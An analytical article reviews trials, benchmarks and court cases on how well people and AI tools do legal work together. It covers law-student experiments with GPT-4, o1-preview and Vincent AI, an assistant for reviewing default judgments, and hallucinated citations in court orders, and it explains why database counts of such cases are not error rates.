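*Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024) reports the first randomized trial of AI assistance with legal analysis. In the summer of 2023, 60 law students each completed four tasks, such as drafting a contract or a client memo, with or without GPT-4. The researchers graded the work blind. GPT-4 changed the average grade by between −0.07 and +0.24 on a 4-point scale, depending on the task, but it cut the time by 12–32%. Where it improved quality, weaker students gained the most.

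*AI-Powered Lawyering* (Schwarcz, Manning and colleagues, 2026) tested two newer tools on 127 law students. OpenAI's o1-preview is a 2024 model that works through a problem before answering. Vincent AI is a legal research tool that retrieves real legal sources and bases its answers on them. Each student did two tasks without AI, two with o1-preview and two with Vincent, assigned at random. The results below come from LawNext's *Another new study of legal AI shows some models can significantly improve* (2025), except for the four hallucinations in work done without AI, which come from *Ready for Primetime* (2025), a press release by Vincent's maker, vLex.

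| | No AI | o1-preview | Vincent AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality (four of the six tasks) | baseline | 10–28% higher | 8–15% higher |
| Time (five of the six tasks) | baseline | 12–28% less | 14–37% less |
| Hallucinations in submitted work | 4 | 11 | 3 |

Most of the improvement was in clarity, organization and professionalism. Students with o1-preview also wrote better legal analysis on three tasks. The evidence on accuracy was mixed, and the only clear gain was with o1-preview on a task that involved analyzing a single document. Neither tool improved the quality of the non-disclosure agreement, the only contract in the trial. A client who cared mainly about legal accuracy would therefore have gained much less than the overall grades suggest.

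Schwarcz and colleagues also report that the tools raised productivity by 50–130% on five tasks. The upper end of that range is higher than the separate results for quality and time would suggest. o1-preview's largest quality gain and largest time saving were both 28%, which together give 1.28/0.72, or 78% more quality per minute. The productivity figures may be averages of individual students' results, which a few very fast students can raise a lot.

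The hallucination counts are too small to rank the tools with confidence. Students used each tool on about 254 assignments. If o1-preview had made no difference, a split at least as uneven as 11 to 4 would still have occurred about 12% of the time. vLex announced that Vincent hallucinated even less than the students working without AI, but the difference is a single hallucination. (vLex and OpenAI gave the students free access to their tools, but Schwarcz and colleagues got their funding from the two law schools and two law firms.)

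These hallucinations are the ones students left in the work they submitted. The trial had no AI-alone condition, so nobody knows how many others the tools produced and the students removed. The trial shows augmentation, but without an AI-alone condition it can't test for synergy.

### Revising a memo with AI

In another trial, described in Minnesota Law's *AI and the Future of Human Legal Reasoning*, Bednar, Cleveland, Erbsen and Schwarcz had about 100 law students do legal work in three separate stages. The students synthesized legal sources, applied them to a client's problem, and revised the resulting memo.

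| Stage | Who used AI | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Synthesis | One of the two groups | That group's work was 50–70% better, and faster |
| Application | Nobody | The group that had used AI still did better |
| Revision | Everybody | Weaker memos often improved, and stronger ones sometimes got worse |

The American Arbitration Association's *Can AI Make Lawyers Better?* reports that the second result surprised the researchers, who suggest that AI gave the students a better foundation for the next stage. This could mean that the students understood the law better, or just that they had better notes. Giving everyone the same notes before the second stage would help separate the two explanations.

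The revision stage seems to show AI helping weak writers and harming strong ones, but some of this pattern would appear even if AI had no effect. Suppose every memo deserves a 75, but graders sometimes score 5 points too high and sometimes 5 points too low. The memos that got 80 are then labeled "strong" and those that got 70 "weak". If new graders score the same memos again, unrevised, both groups average 75, so the weak memos seem to have gained 5 points and the strong ones to have lost 5.

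Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A control group that revised without AI would have shown how large this effect was, but in this trial everyone revised with AI. Another solution is to have one grader sort the memos into weak and strong and a different grader measure how much they changed.

AI may still have made some good memos worse, as the break-even formula predicts for drafts with few errors to correct. The researchers think AI sometimes replaced careful thinking. They could check this by seeing whether the students who lost points had accepted the AI's changes unaltered.

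### A benchmark of contract drafts

A September 2025 benchmark appears to show synergy in contract drafting. According to Artificial Lawyer's *AI Tools Sometimes Better Than Human Lawyers*, experienced lawyers produced reliable drafts in 56.7% of tasks, AI tools in 57%, and people using AI tools in 61.5%.

The benchmark was probably too small to establish this difference. The best lawyer produced a reliable draft 70% of the time and the best AI tool 73.3%. These percentages correspond to 21 and 22 out of 30, so the best tool may have beaten the best lawyer by one draft. Each group would need 800 to 900 independent drafts to distinguish 61.5% from 56.7% or 57% with reasonable confidence. At 30 drafts per person, each group would need around 30 people, and more if some are better than others.

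The figure for AI alone is also uncertain. Artificial Lawyer gives reliability scores of 57.6% for specialized legal tools and 58.3% for general-purpose ones, which can't average 57%. If the true average is about 58%, people using AI lead AI alone by 3.5 points rather than 4.5.

Legalbenchmarking.ai ran the test with a five-person team that included practicing lawyers and the chief product officer of another AI company, Jenni AI. Some vendors took part but then withdrew or asked not to be named. If the ones that withdrew had done badly, the remaining results would overstate AI's reliability.

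The benchmark also shows how much the scoring rules matter. Where a draft carried a high legal risk, the specialized tools gave an explicit warning in 83% of their outputs, the general-purpose tools in 55%, and the lawyers in none. A client would probably want these warnings, but a lawyer might normally give them in a phone call or a covering email, and a test that scores only the draft would not count those.

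### Reviewing default judgments

The strongest legal evidence on synergy comes from a narrower task, where correct answers can be established more reliably. If someone is sued over a debt and doesn't respond, the company that owns the debt can ask for a default judgment, a win without a trial. The court should first check that the company has met the legal requirements, such as that the debt is not too old. At the Superior Court of Los Angeles, staff attorneys have about four minutes per case for this check.

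In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) audited 188 cases in which the court had granted default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented the judgment, 10% should have resulted in a smaller judgment, and 32% needed amendments before judgment. They then built an assistant, based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, that indicates whether a case meets each requirement and highlights the supporting passages in the court file.

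The researchers recruited 66 law students, gave them 80 minutes of training and randomly assigned them to review cases with or without the assistant. Each student had 12 cases and up to 10 minutes per case. For the answer key, three law-student research assistants checked every case independently, and the majority decided. (The court's own decisions would have made a poor answer key. In a random sample of 92 requests, the court had rejected none, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment.)

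With the assistant, students were 25.9% faster on the average requirement, and their accuracy rose by 5.3 percentage points, a relative increase of 6.0%. The study also reports how accurate the assistant was by itself.

| Requirement | Students alone | AI alone | Students with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Amount owed when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 95% |
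| Debtor's address | 85% | 89% | 92% |
| Record of who has owned the debt | 88% | 92% | 93% |
| Proof that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

Students with the assistant did better than both baselines on six of the seven requirements, which is a pattern of synergy. But their advantage over the AI alone averages only about 1 percentage point, and the researchers did not find it statistically significant. The evidence for augmentation is much stronger.

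Accuracy is also misleading here because most cases meet most requirements. Working back from the study's percentages gives the following numbers of errors in each condition, out of 1,428 decisions (204 case reviews with seven requirements each):

| | Defects missed | False alarms | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students alone | 22 | 145 | 167 |
| AI alone | – | – | 106 |
| Students with AI | 14 | 77 | 91 |
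| Approving everything | 89 | 0 | 89 |

Someone who approved every requirement without reading the file would have made slightly fewer errors than the students with AI, but would have missed all 89 defects, of which the students caught 75. The students' work is better if a missed defect counts at least slightly more than a false alarm. It almost certainly should, because a missed defect can cost someone part of their wages, while a false alarm mainly wastes time.

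The same numbers give a rough idea of how much longer this kind of review will be useful. Students lowered the AI's 106 errors to 91. According to Worledge and colleagues, they caught most of the AI's mistakes, which means at least 54. If they corrected that many, they must also have made at least 39 errors on requirements that the AI had judged correctly. If reviewers correct 51% of the AI's errors and wrongly change 3% of its correct judgments, review stops reducing the total number of errors once the AI's error rate falls to about 5.5%. The AI's error rate was 7.4%, so a somewhat better model could be more accurate alone than with the same students reviewing its work, unless they changed how they reviewed.

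The students saved the most time on requirements that involved searching many pages for a fact, such as a payment date, because the assistant found the passage and they only had to check it. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI assistance will help most where people can verify an answer faster than produce one. Highlighted passages help less with omissions, since the reviewer may still need to search the whole file to confirm that a document is missing.

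Court staff may respond differently from the students because they have more experience but less time, and don't normally work from a checklist like the one both groups of students had. Over months of use, they might also come to trust the assistant too much or too little. The results may also rest on fewer students than the 66 who took part, since at 12 cases each, the 204 reviews in each condition would come from only 17. Worledge and colleagues plan a year-long study at the court, which should give better evidence on these points.

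### Invented citations that reached the court

Outside experiments, the most visible sign of failed review is a court filing citing a nonexistent case. Anyone can detect this by looking up the case, even without legal training. An invented citation therefore works much like an error planted to test reviewers. If it reaches the judge, either nobody looked it up or somebody ignored the result.

The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 case in New York. Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* reports that lawyers used ChatGPT for research and submitted at least six nonexistent decisions. When the court questioned them, they first stood by the cases and supplied copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also made up. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000.

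Judges, too, can miss invented cases. The Volokh Conspiracy (2025), a legal blog, explains that judges in many American state courts commonly ask a lawyer for one of the parties to draft the court's order. The judge then reviews the lawyer's draft, whether or not the lawyer used AI to write it.

A woman asked a Georgia court to reopen her divorce because she had not been properly notified of it. The court refused, in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist. Judge Watkins (2025), in *Shahid v. Esaam*, noted that the husband's lawyer appeared to have prepared the order and had cited the same two cases in an earlier filing. The invented cases had passed at least two checks, the lawyer's and the trial judge's.

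The wife pointed out the problem on appeal. The husband's lawyer filed a reply that didn't address it. Of the reply's 15 citations, seven were to nonexistent cases and four were to real cases that had nothing to do with the argument. The appeals court canceled the order, sent the case back for a new hearing and fined the lawyer $2,500, the maximum. It said the errors looked like the work of generative AI, but made no finding about who or what had put the invented cases into the order.

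The AI's role is clearer in a later Georgia case. Hannah Payne, who was serving a life sentence for murder, asked for a new trial. The trial court refused in an order that the prosecutor, whose brief had cited nonexistent cases, had largely prepared, as Justice Land (2026) explains in *Payne v. State*. The prosecutor acknowledged using AI to draft the order, according to the ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use*. In May 2026 the Georgia Supreme Court barred the prosecutor from appearing before it for six months and told the trial court to issue a new order without fake citations.

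A month later, Georgia's Court of Appeals reviewed another order drafted by a lawyer. Berman (2026), in *Trial Court's Order Contained Hallucinated Mistake*, quotes the court's finding that the order misquoted cases, ignored binding precedent and relied on at least one hallucinated case, and that the trial court had noticed none of these errors. The errors in all three orders came to light because somebody appealed. If the losing party can't afford an appeal, an order like this may stand without anyone checking it.

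### Why the number of cases is not an error rate

Researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions involving material that AI made up. It contained 2,334 cases by November 23, 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mostly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem.

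The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material. Charlotin states that it does not track all fake citations or all use of AI in court filings. Most of the cases involve people representing themselves, as Hicks (2026) notes in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, so the total does not measure how well lawyers review AI drafts.

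Even a complete list of the lawyers' cases would not show how often their review fails. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, gives the relevant formula for institutions that review AI output:

errors observed = number of documents × error rate × detection rate

The database gives only the left-hand side. Very different combinations on the right would produce the 376 cases recorded in the third quarter. These are three invented ones:

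| AI-assisted filings | Share with an invented citation | Share of those that a court detects and mentions | Cases in the database |
|---|---|---|---|
| 47,000 | 1% | 80% | 376 |
| 470,000 | 0.1% | 80% | 376 |
| 470,000 | 0.8% | 10% | 376 |

One filing in 100 contains an invented citation in the first row, and one in 1,000 does in the second. The error rate in the third row is almost as high as in the first, but courts miss or don't mention nine out of ten of the errors.

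The decline is hard to interpret for the same reason. Between the first and third quarters, the number of cases fell by 19%. If AI-assisted filings grew by 20% and courts detected the same share of errors, the error rate fell by about 32%. If courts also became a third less likely to notice or mention invented citations, the error rate hardly changed. The figures for recent quarters may also rise as Charlotin finds more decisions.

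Hicks cites a survey in which 96% of summer associates (law students working at firms over the summer) said they used AI at work in 2026, up from 80% a year earlier. Surveys like this can show that AI use is common, but not how many court filings it affects.

Tests of the AI alone don't solve the problem either. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found AI legal research tools hallucinated 17–33% of the time, even though they retrieve real sources. That is the error rate before anyone checks the answers. To estimate the error rate in filings, we would also need to know how many of the errors lawyers correct.

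Researchers could measure the error rate in filings directly by looking up every citation in a random sample. Hicks's organization, the Free Law Project, offers free tools for checking citations against court records, so a large sample would be affordable. If the researchers checked 3,000 filings by lawyers and found invented citations in 12, the rate would be 0.4%, with a 95% interval of roughly 0.2% to 0.7%. They would also need to know which filings involved AI, since people make citation errors too.

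Looking up citations would miss real cases that don't support the argument, like the four in the Georgia appeal. Finding those requires reading the cited cases, which takes far longer, so researchers could do it for a smaller random sample. To learn what the lawyers' review contributed, they would also need the AI's original drafts, which courts don't receive.
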